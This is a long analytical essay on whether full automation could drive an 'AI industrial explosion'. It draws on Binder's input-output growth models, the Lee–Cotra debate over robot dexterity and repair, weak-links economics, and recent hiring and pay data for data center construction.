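Growth on this scale would use up the best mineral deposits first. Copper is probably the most important constraint among the metals. Miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and now dig ore with about 0.5%. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining about as much as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that the ore would then contain about 0.37% copper, and that each ton of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining capital as it does today. In an economy ten times today's size, each ton would need 3.3 times as much.

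Even so, metals hardly slow growth in the model, because mining them is a small part of the economy. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times their present capital, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. But the calculation doesn't hold for ore with less than roughly 0.1% copper, where the metal no longer forms separate grains that a mill can pick out, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Long before ores became that poor, manufacturers could switch many uses to aluminum, which is far more plentiful. An aluminum cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs about half as much.

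Oil is a much bigger problem. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and Binder calculates that what remains could not support an economy five times today's size. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. In the model, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.45. Replacing them with nuclear power lowers it to 0.50. As in the toy case with expensive energy, growth slows because the power plants take more machines to build, which leaves fewer for everything else.

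The third row of the results table is too optimistic. It is meant to cover both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels, but it puts growth at 0.70 a year, well above what either solar or nuclear power allows. If growth started from the solar figure of 0.45 instead, the same lags would bring it down to about 0.40, and the same consumption to about 0.20. The economy would then double about every three and a half years, not every 2.2. The solar figure also assumes four hours of storage, which Binder conceded to a reader is too little for reliable power. Cheaper panels and batteries would raise that figure to 0.49 by 2035 if costs fall as projected.

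The fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion* shows that power would dominate a solar economy built with current technology. Counting direct and indirect inputs, a solar power sector takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, compared with less than three weeks for steel and about a month for machine tools. Without fossil fuels, getting back to annual doubling would therefore require some improvement in solar, such as the much faster systems that Binder designs later in the series.

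Construction lags slow growth less than one might expect. With no other delays, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.60 if buildings come into use a year after the economy commits resources to them, and to 0.49 if the lag is two years. The lag is only about half the construction time, because builders use some materials at the start and others just before the end. The six-month lag for buildings in the main results therefore means about a year of construction, which is near the fast end of what factories take today.

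### How much people would keep

Consumption reduces the growth rate more than any other single factor. Growth theorists after von Neumann added it to his model, and Morishima (1960) proved in *Economic Expansion and the Interest Rate in Generalized von Neumann Models* that steady growth is still possible. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* derives the simplest case, in which the growth rate equals the rate of return on capital times the share of profits that owners save. Capital in the toy economy returns 0.625 a year, so if owners saved half their profits, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.31 a year.

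To decide how much people would save, Binder uses a standard model of a planner who weighs consumption now against consumption later:

growth rate = (Von Neumann growth rate − *ρ*) ÷ *θ*

The discount rate, *ρ*, is how much less the planner values the future for each year of delay. *θ* measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If *θ* is high, people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to consume less now. Binder's results fit a discount rate of 0.10 and a *θ* of 1.5. With a Von Neumann rate of 0.59, these values give growth of about 0.33, close to the 0.32 in the table.

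The result is sensitive to these choices about preferences. Binder cites estimates of *θ* between about 1 and 2, which give doubling times from 1.4 to 2.8 years at the same discount rate. His 20-month doubling time for an economy that reinvests half its output seems to leave out mining costs and lags, since it implies a doubling time of ten months when everything is reinvested. Including them raises the 20-month figure to a little over two years.

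People's consumption could still rise very fast in a rapidly growing economy. If consumption stayed at half of output, it would double whenever output did.

### How older methods could be faster

The calculation so far assumes the production methods of 2017, which suit expensive workers and low interest rates. In Part 3 of his series, Binder switches to methods that suit cheap labor and very high interest rates, still using only existing technology. His central estimate is that the automated economy would double every four to eight months if everything were reinvested, a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year.

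Binder is most confident that automated firms could stop building for people, since they wouldn't need most offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. This change raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 if construction is as fast as the best current examples.

Owners would also want shorter-lived equipment. At an interest rate of 5%, it makes sense to pay extra for a machine that runs for 30 years. But an economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in that time, so by the end the machine's output would be negligible compared with the economy's. It would be better to build a cheaper machine that wears out quickly and use the savings to build another one now. It is uncertain how much cheaper equipment could get. Foundations, for example, still have to hold up a building, and the limits Binder uses for each kind of equipment are engineering estimates by the AI model Claude, not based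 on measurements.

Since robots and compute would replace a worker for about 8% of the present wage, firms would also go back to using more labor and fewer specialized machines. Binder finds that the Von Neumann growth rate of the US economy, calculated as if labor were free, has more than halved since 1947. Companies spent those decades replacing workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each unit of output. Much of that change would slow the growth of an economy that can manufacture its workers.

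He therefore lets a computer choose among US production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, but only for the 97 sectors whose products are similar enough to compare, such as electricity and aluminum. A modern economy supplies the robots and computers. A sector that uses 1947 methods has to take all of that year's inputs, including the old construction methods. The computer picks the older methods for much of heavy industry.

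| Changes to 2017 methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest current construction times only | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Nothing built for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
| The same, with older methods for all 97 sectors, better-run plants and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months |

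The evidence for a doubling time of seven to nine months is much better than the evidence for five. A ton of aluminum or a kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in any year, but the last row also relies on comparing goods like machinery by their inflation-adjusted value, and on estimates of durability. Binder did not recalculate the effect of depletion for any of these rates. They also all assume that nobody consumes anything. If people do consume, with the same preferences as before, a doubling time of four to eight months becomes roughly seven to fourteen.

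These results are evidence against even faster estimates based on current factories. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, so an economy that could make its own workers might double every month or so. In Binder's calculation, the economy would take six months to double even if every 2017 plant ran every hour of the week with free labor, so monthly doubling would need better technology as well as more robots.

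### Who would buy it all?

Binder's growth rates measure physical output, which isn't the same as GDP. GDP weights products by their prices, and robots would make some goods vastly cheaper than others. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity". Suppose people spend a tenth of their money on machines, and each year the number they buy doubles while the price halves. If nothing else changes, real GDP grows by only about 8% a year under the formula US statisticians use.

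For this reason, Binder declines to convert his results into GDP. Yet he says in the first part of his series that economists who expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth would be wrong by an order of magnitude if AI fully automated the economy. Those economists are mostly forecasting GDP, so his results can't be compared directly with their forecasts.

A more basic objection is that people might not want so much. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. If firms produce things because somebody eventually wants them, growth should slow to the rate at which human wants grow, as long as humans remain in control.

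Factories also buy goods, which partly explains how output could grow without waiting for consumer demand. In the fastest-growing economy, almost everything goes to other producers. But the owners still need a reason to keep building. Another reader suggested imagining automated factories spreading across an alien planet, regardless of what its native animals wanted. That shows such growth is physically possible, but it doesn't show that human owners would choose it.

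Binder argues that there is a great deal of unmet demand. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. This is a good reason to expect demand to last for the first few doublings. It is weaker support for expecting demand to last through later ones, because a tenfold increase takes only about three and a third doublings, or about seven years at 2.2 years per doubling.

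People would also need the money to buy these things. If robots replaced workers, much of the income would go to the owners of capital. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, argues that this could keep investment going, because owners save more of their income than workers do. The extra saving lowers the return investors require, which supports high share prices and rapid building. But in his model the boom lasts only while investors expect it to last. If they lost confidence, construction could stop even though the robots were still able to build.

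The remaining reply is that owners would reinvest to keep up with each other. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will have more than twice the second's output after two years, and could have more than twice as many weapons. Forethought's summary of its interview with Binder describes low-growth restraint as unstable for this reason. The reader who had asked about the cars answered that arms races and grand projects are particular scenarios, not the normal course of an economy. The reader is probably right that growth far beyond what people want to consume would require a scenario of that kind.

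## Why robots may spread slowly in the physical world

Binder's growth rates apply only once machines can do every task in production. Even if all his arithmetic is right, robots could add little to growth for decades, because the last tasks might take that long to automate.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, holds roughly this view. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), he debates Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Their subject is *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems that run their own mines, factories, chip plants and robots, and can keep increasing in number without human labor. If a plague killed everyone, such systems could keep the power on, repair whatever broke and mine quartz for new chips.

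Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. In January, in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she had called it plausible within five to ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree more about robots than about AI's intelligence. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years, but he doubts it would have enough capable robots to control.

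Self-sufficiency is a stricter test than fast growth, because output could double several times while people still did a few of the jobs. Cotra calls it a late milestone.

### Hands and touch

Lee doubts that today's humanoids have good enough hands. Robots can dance, which is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force, which people judge using the many touch sensors in their hands. Cotra suspects that humanoids aren't very useful yet mainly because their AI is bad, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If she's right, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful, and manufacturers already build thousands or tens of thousands of them. But she would want to know more about the physical limits, including whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million.

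In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that AI can't learn to use hands from the data companies are collecting. The humanoid makers Figure and Tesla had said they would train their robots on video of people doing chores. Video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or when an object starts to slip.

Brooks argues that researchers lack touch data comparable to the data behind machine learning's earlier successes in speech recognition, image labeling and language models. Engineers had already put that data into a form that kept what people need, even though the systems seemed to learn straight from raw data. Speech recognition, for example, builds on the work of telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs to understand it. Nobody has comparable ways to record a touch, store it and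 replay it to someone else, so researchers don't know quite what to measure and have no large archive of touch to train a robot on.

A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. In the first, she takes seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she takes about four times as long and fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table.

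Brooks concludes from this that robots will need a far better sense of touch than any laboratory has built. But the woman did light the match, and a robot that was four times slower than a person could still do one person's work by working four times as many hours. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* puts the cost of a robot's body at $30,000 and the cost of a worker at $70,000 a year. At those costs, the robot would pay for itself in about five months. A robot might do worse than the woman, though, because she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense force through her muscles.

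Binder gives other evidence that a good controller can make up for a poor hand. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. These examples make it likely that clumsy robots could do a lot of skilled work. They don't show that such robots could do all of it cheaply, because, as Binder says, remote control was worth the trouble only where a person couldn't go.

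Robot fingers also break. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and most robots still have a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks has a stake in the argument, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it makes them when humanoids are coming. He also describes work at MIT that could weaken his case. Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so that a person's fingers move the robot's while a computer records what the robot touches.

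Factories may be able to do most of their work without hands. *Toward deep automation* notes that one jointed robot hand cost €110,000 in 2022, several times Binder's price for a whole robot, and argues that humanoids make little sense in mass production. Suppose a product takes 1,000 motions to make. Instead of using general-purpose robots, a factory could pass the product along a line of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line makes 1,000 times as much per dollar. Assembling the line would still take human dexterity, but only once for millions of products.

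Lee also expects specialized machines to win, but he thinks people will keep working alongside them. If a cheap machine can do 90% of a task and a person only has to bring it a box of parts, few firms will pay for a robot that can replace the person. He therefore treats rising humanoid production as an early warning that people are becoming replaceable. If robotics advanced quickly but factories made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Binder would expect few humanoids whether or not people were still essential. Cotra suggests a better measure would be the number of people the whole production chain still needs. Nobody has counted them, but she guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions.

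### Repair and the wait after a prototype

A working prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee thinks durability matters as much as hands do, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend, as people do for solar panels, once good robots existed and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production starts, but said this wouldn't solve the repair problem.

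Repairs matter less if robots can do them. Suppose each robot needs eight hours of a human technician's time a week. One technician can then look after five robots, which do the work of about 20 people if they run nearly around the clock. Repairs would therefore still require one person for about every 20 people's worth of robot work. If other robots could do the repairs, even weekly breakdowns might be tolerable, provided the parts were cheap. Repair is thus mostly another skilled job to automate, though an awkward one because every fault is a little different.

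Cotra also thinks AI might skip motors and steel by inventing small machines that work more like living things. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He points out that engineers can build an airliner but are nowhere close to building a bird that flies as efficiently and can land on a branch.

Lee expects delay mainly because he has seen it before. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that the margins were thin and that the robots needed too much engineering, repair and human help. He expects 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid with all the abilities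 of a person and a fleet of 100 million to a billion.

The delivery robots are a weak precedent for that estimate, because investors have much less reason to hurry with a machine that earns a little on each lunch it delivers than with one that pays for itself in months. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, made a similar point about chip factories, where the rewards for automation look far larger.

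The driverless taxi company Waymo is a better precedent, because its market was enormous. Lee says its software could already handle 99% of cases ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. The taxis now work, but Waymo still needs years to build enough of them and get regulators' approval. Much of the earlier wait, however, was for better software. Lee thinks robot software could be good enough within ten years, and after that the only remaining delays would be for factories and permits.

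Binder argues that such delays would postpone an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He considers a few extra years of adoption negligible, given that nobody knows whether general AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects general AI to spread more like a wave of skilled immigrants, who can start work in existing firms, than like the car. This seems right for office work, but physical work also requires robot bodies, which have to be built first.

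### Scattered jobs and unwritten know-how

Some work is hard to automate because it is spread thinly over the world. People climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. Lee says a robot might do 99% of such a job and still need a person there for the rest. If the supply chain needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

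Cotra asked whether a few thousand people could fill these gaps for a civilization of AIs with millions of robots. Lee said no, though he didn't know whether it would take millions of people or hundreds of millions. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of the remaining jobs at about the same time, just as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time because companies trained them on a very broad mix of text.

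Until that happens, work scattered across many sites needs more people than its total hours suggest. Suppose 100 mines each need a person for one hour in every 100. That adds up to one person's work, but if faults come without warning, each mine has to keep somebody nearby. Remote control would help when a robot can physically do the job and only its judgment fails, because one expert in Santiago could then serve many mines.

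Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this know-how because it is so valuable, and that a very capable AI could rediscover much of it by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

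The thought experiment makes the problem look harder than it would be in practice. Chip workers wouldn't vanish before the machines took over, so AI could learn beside them for years. Lee allows that by then some AIs might have the information that other AIs need. But he doubts that replacing these workers would be as profitable as Cotra expects, since chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already. If a lack of expertise keeps companies from building more factories, AI would have to acquire that expertise before it could relieve the chip shortage.

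### Why a few missing tasks can matter so much

Jones's weak-links model calculates how much output the economy would lose to such leftover tasks. The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, just as a car needs four wheels however many engines the factory has. At any value below one, the scarcest tasks limit output, however cheap the others become. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.5, which is close to the typical estimate for labor and capital.

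With that value, the formula is simple. If machines took over a share *X* of the economy, measured by cost, and did that work for free in unlimited amounts, output would grow by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *X*)

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so automating it perfectly would raise output by about 2%. Workers receive about two-thirds of US income. If half of that pays for mental work, then mental work accounts for one-third of income, and perfect AI for all of it would make output 1.5 times as large. These estimates assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. At 0.25, automating all mental work would raise output by only 14%, while at 0.75 output would more than triple.

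A 50% gain would still be a big change. Spread over ten years, it would add about four percentage points to annual growth. According to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), US income per person has grown by only about 2% a year for the past 150 years.

The history of computing fits the idea of weak links. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000. Computing became so cheap that it no longer held production back. They also estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines improved as they did, the growth in productivity since then would have disappeared. If automation was half as fast as they measured, 45% of the growth would still have disappeared.

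In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth accelerates, but output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate. By 2060, it is 19% higher. If AI also made research 25% more productive, output in 2040 would be 22% higher instead of 4%. The simulation is much weaker evidence against an industrial explosion than the formula is, because its pace of automation is based on the past, when machines took over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. That figure comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in which year, and Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are likely to change.

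The result depends heavily on the pace of automation. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* considers a case in which the share of tasks left to people halves every six months. That share would fall from a half to about 3% in two years, and the limit set by the formula would rise from twice today's output to 32 times. The post calls this assumption extremely aggressive, because firms take time to adopt what AI can do. The formula explains why partial automation achieves so little, but it can't be used to predict when automation will be complete.

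### Can one part of the economy grow without the rest?

The formula also assumes that all parts of the economy have to grow together. One reply is that the economy is a network of industries that buy from each other, and a group of industries can grow on its own if it needs little from the others. Automated mines, steel mills and machine shops could keep expanding even if no robot ever replaced a doctor. Something like this happened in the industrial revolution, when economies that had mostly produced food came to produce mostly manufactured goods.

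The counterargument is that supply links connect nearly all industries. Almost every industry uses steel, copper wire or concrete, or buys from one that does, and the makers of these staples have many suppliers too. An automated industrial region in the Australian outback would have to make nearly all the staples itself, about as cheaply as the rest of the world does. On this view, its economy would need to be as big as a large country's, and by then it would include most industries anyway.

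Binder's one-year doubling time already accounts for these connections, because the input-output tables behind it record them. Dense connections therefore can't prevent fast growth by themselves. They determine which industries have to grow together, including most of heavy industry. Much of today's economy doesn't have to grow with them, even some of what industry itself now buys. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* mentions, for example, the lunches a mining company provides for its workers.

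*The AI industrial explosion, part 2* also has a simple model of an automated sector that starts from nothing inside the ordinary economy. Investors supply it with goods from outside, and it reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13% of US output each year, about what the country now invests in buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve. The smaller investment adds only about seven years because growth compounds. But the model assumes that the sector can make everything it needs without people from the first day, which Lee disputes.

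In the more detailed model in part 2, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, while electric power takes years to double. The growing industries can't grow entirely separately, because they compete for each other's products. The rejoinder is right that the core would be large and tightly connected, but it goes too far in treating the whole economy as one unit.

The economist Pascual Restrepo, in a 2025 chapter on the long-run effects of general AI, makes a similar distinction between *bottleneck work*, which is essential for growth, and *supplementary work*, which is not. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and growth continues even if people keep some supplementary jobs. Babysitting is supplementary, but repairing a pump at a copper mine is bottleneck work. Lee's examples matter because so many of them are in the industrial core.

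### If people must still do one task in 20

Even inside the core, Binder doesn't think a few human tasks would stop growth early. His 20-fold estimate is for an economy in which people still do one task in 20, and it assumes that workers freed from the other 19 tasks move to that one.

The arithmetic is right if displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, and machines take over 19 of them. If all 95 displaced workers join the five on the last task, together they can do 20 times as much of it. If only half of the 95 can switch, output can grow 10.5-fold. If one in ten can, it can grow only 2.9-fold, and if none can, it can't grow at all.

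Jones and Tonetti also get a factor of 20 from automating 95% of tasks, but for a different reason. In their calculation, nobody changes jobs, and extra output from the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarce one. Their model can also show what happens if workers do move:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if workers stay where they are | Gain if all freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | None | 20-fold |
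| 0.25 | 2.7-fold | 54-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder's figure therefore rests on a cautious assumption about how well one input can substitute for another and a generous one about how easily workers can change jobs. The cautious assumption seems right for factories, where extra welds can't make up for a missing bearing, so the argument depends almost entirely on how quickly people can change jobs.

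If output doubled every year, the last task would need to go from five workers to ten after one year, 20 after two, 40 after three and 80 after four. Only five of the other 95 workers would have to switch to it in the first year, but 40 would in the fourth. Training would make this harder. If it took three years, 35 people would have to be in training at the start, or seven for each experienced worker who could teach them.

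AI could greatly shorten the training. Lee accepts that people with cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's instructions a decade or more before robots could replace them. If the last tasks need human hands but not expertise, almost any able-bodied person could help, and Binder's assumption becomes much more reasonable. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with such work, but some might for enough money, and firms whose output depended on them could afford to pay very well.

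A freed office worker in Ohio would also have to move to Chile to work at a mine there, and scattered sites would use up the available workers faster than Binder's calculation allows. The last task would involve thousands of different jobs, although the calculation treats it as a single job that anyone can take. A shortage of workers in one of those jobs could delay the rest.

Binder finally argues that by the time output has grown 20-fold, people will probably have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks. At one doubling a year, that allows a little over four years. Waymo needed much longer to deal with its last 1% of cases, and the remaining tasks would be the ones that every earlier attempt had failed to automate. An economy with general AI and 20 times today's output could put far more effort into them, so Binder may well be right, but he offers no direct evidence. If he is wrong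 and the workforce stays the same size, output could then grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks, a rate that Jones and Tonetti put at about 0.5% a year.

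## The jobs in building data centers, power plants and factories

The data center boom is already testing how quickly people can move into work that machines can't yet do. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chip designer Nvidia, described AI as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, cloud data centers, AI models and applications. He argued that AI creates jobs across the economy because companies have to build and operate every layer. Nvidia's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’* lists plumbers, electricians, steelworkers and network technicians among the workers in demand.

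Huang also said that there was a "great shortage" of people building chip and computer factories, and that their pay had "nearly doubled", to six figures (Lichtenberg and Nolan, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AI bubble fears are dwarfed*). He was discussing whether AI spending was a bubble, and said the world had spent only a few hundred billion of the trillions of dollars it would need. He has a commercial interest in the argument because Nvidia sells the chips that fill the data centers, but readers can check much of what he said about jobs and pay against official statistics.

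His argument combines *building jobs*, which last while a facility is under construction, with *operating jobs*, which last while it runs. The evidence for building jobs is much better.

### Hiring so far

Spending on data center construction rose 8.6% in September 2026. Since May it had grown at an annual rate of 217%, fast enough to double about every seven months (Obando, *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September*, 2026). Construction employment has grown far more slowly. It rose 1.3% in the year to September (Associated General Contractors of America, *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%*, 2026), then fell by 3,000 in October (Contractor, *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October*, 2026).

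The boom is clearer among specialist contractors. Those who wire data centers, factories and offices added 80,600 jobs in the year through November, while those who work on houses lost 27,800. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The economy's thirst for data centers is using up workers homebuilders need*, took both figures from the federal jobs report.

The number of jobs operating data centers has barely changed this year. The industry that includes data centers employed 467,500 people in January 2026 and 466,100 in May, after seasonal adjustment, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Computing Infrastructure Providers* (2026). Employment had grown quickly before the current boom, from 306,000 jobs in 2016 to 501,000 in 2023, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025), though the two sets of figures may not be strictly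 comparable.

The official count probably includes many people who don't work in data centers. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics lists about 56,000 private workplaces in data processing and hosting, but the country has only about 4,200 to 5,400 data centers, according to the economist Michael Hicks in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*. Most of the workplaces must therefore be something else, such as web-hosting offices. If those offices are cutting staff, their losses could mask job growth at data centers.

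Industry figures are much higher. NetChoice (2026), a lobby group for internet companies, claims that data centers supported 5.5 million American jobs in 2024, including 4.5 further jobs for each direct one. That implies about a million direct jobs, more than twice the official count. A photo caption in *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026) gives a forecast of 650,000 data center positions by 2026, about 40% more than the official count for May.

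### Pay and shortages

Pay in the trades has risen faster than average, but it hasn't come close to doubling. Osmonbekov reports an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG that found weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists rose nearly 7% a year from early 2024 to early 2026 in the dozen states where developers are building the most data centers. Pay across all industries nationwide rose about 4% a year over the same period. Over two years, those rates amount to raises of about 14% and 8%.

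Pay data from small firms are more mixed. Gusto's *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America’s AI Data Center Hotspots* found that some trades earned 20% more in the hotspots than elsewhere, but electricians earned slightly less. Gusto's data leave out many of the large union contractors that often pay the most for data center work.

Huang's claim about six-figure salaries is easier to believe. Construction workers on projects other than data centers earned an average of $62,000, according to data from the hiring platform Skillit reported by Fortune (2025). Indeed Hiring Lab found that hourly installation workers at data centers earn 42% more than similar workers elsewhere. Applying that premium to Skillit's average gives about $88,000, and ten hours of overtime a week at time and a half would raise it to about $121,000. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different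 groups of workers, but it shows how someone could earn six figures even if the going rate hasn't doubled.

There is also good evidence of a shortage. Unemployment in construction was 3.6% in October, compared with 4.1% overall, and the Associated General Contractors reported that the number of jobseekers with construction experience had fallen sharply. But not every builder is short of workers. Layoffs, openings, hires and quits were all higher in October than a year earlier, according to *Construction's labor market turnover sped up in October* (Phillips, 2026).

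Forecasts of how many workers the boom needs vary partly because they measure different things. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘a lot’ of six-figure jobs in plumbing* (Fore, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the United States would need another 130,000 electricians, 240,000 construction laborers and 150,000 supervisors between 2023 and 2030. That is about 74,000 more workers a year, close to the 80,600 jobs nonresidential contractors added in the past year. IRMI, an insurance publisher, cites an estimate of almost 350,000 openings in 2026, but openings include vacancies left by people who quit or retire.

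All of these are modest compared with Huang's 2025 claim to Britain's Channel 4 News that the skilled trades would boom and would have to keep "doubling and doubling and doubling every single year". The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of electricians' jobs to grow 9% over the next decade. At that rate, it would double in about 80 years.

### New jobs and moved jobs

A new building job adds less to total employment if the person who takes it leaves another job unfilled. Homebuilders say this is happening to them. Richard Osika, a developer and contractor, told Osmonbekov that when a large data center project is hiring nearby, the crews he counts on get "booked out or pulled away". Data center developers pay overtime and cover travel, meals and housing for workers from other parts of the country. They can afford this because labor costs little compared with the income from opening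 sooner.

If everyone who left residential contractors had gone to nonresidential ones, they would account for about a third of the 80,600 added jobs. The other two-thirds must have gone to people from elsewhere, such as new apprentices, workers from other industries and people without jobs. But these figures don't show electricians who moved from building offices or factories to building data centers, because they worked for nonresidential contractors both before and after. So the number of people building data centers may have grown by much more than 80,600, with much of the difference coming from other projects.

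Those other projects are doing badly. Total construction spending in June was 3.2% lower than a year earlier, the 11th straight year-over-year decline, according to KPMG's *Power overtakes manufacturing* (2026). Obando's *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (2026) quotes Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors, saying that projects other than data centers and power are "being held back". The Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026) reports that only half of metropolitan areas added construction jobs over the past year. Atlanta lost the most, even though Georgia's tax breaks for data centers have been among the most generous of any state.

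Simonson mostly blames the slump in homebuilding on high mortgage rates and house prices that are high relative to incomes, and he doubts that data centers are the main reason. If he's right, many of the workers who left homebuilding would have lost their jobs anyway, and data centers gave some of them new ones.

Homebuilders report that workers are harder to find, even though weak demand for houses should make hiring easier. In a September survey by the National Association of Home Builders, the share of builders reporting shortages averaged 47% across nine trades, higher than at any time during the boom of 2004 to 2006. Builders then started over 1.8 million homes a year, compared with about 1.36 million last year. Pay rose 6.7% in a year at nonresidential electrical contractors but only 2.6% at residential ones, the widest gap since at least 2000. Data centers are probably taking some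 of the homebuilders' workers, although other causes, such as immigration enforcement, could also explain part of the shortage.

A smaller construction workforce can make homes more expensive. KPMG found that when immigration enforcement reduced the number of construction workers between 2008 and 2013, the affected counties built fewer homes, and new homes of the same quality cost 12% to 17% more within three years.

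### From jobs to job-years

A headcount treats a six-month job as equal to a twenty-year one. A better unit is the *job-year*, one person working for one year.

Bahar and Wright report in *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets* that Meta's data center in Sarpy County, Nebraska, which broke ground in 2017, employed more than 1,300 builders at the peak of construction and has created more than 300 operating jobs. If construction took four years and employed half the peak number on average, it provided about 2,600 job-years of work, which the operating staff would match in about nine years.

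The chip factories, or fabs, that TSMC and Intel are building near Phoenix, in Maricopa County, Arizona, are a much larger example. *Where the CHIPS Fall* (Wu and Liu, 2026) estimates that construction employment was about 9,700 higher on average between spring 2021 and the end of 2025 than it would have been without them. Over 19 quarters, that is about 46,000 job-years. TSMC had more than 3,000 workers at its Arizona fab in early 2025.

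A Brazilian forecast gives similar proportions. *Data Centers* (2026) cites a study by FGV Projetos, a consultancy, which estimated that a 100-megawatt AI data center would create about 12,560 jobs during construction, including those at suppliers, and about 1,860 permanent ones. Scala, a data center company, helped commission the study. The table assumes that construction takes two years and that all the construction jobs last the full two years.

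| Site | Building job-years | Operating jobs | Years for operating jobs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Nebraska | 2,600 | 300 | 9 |
| TSMC and Intel, Arizona, to end of 2025 | 46,000 | 3,000 (TSMC only) | 15 |
| Brazilian estimate, 100 megawatts | 25,100 | 1,860 | 14 |

The Arizona figure is too high as an estimate for one fab, because builders were also working on Intel's plants and TSMC's later ones. The Brazilian figure would fall to about seven years if the study's 12,560 jobs are job-years. So a facility that runs for 20 years or more may provide more total work in operation than in construction, but for fewer people at a time. In Nebraska, more than 1,300 people worked at once during construction, and about 300 did afterward.

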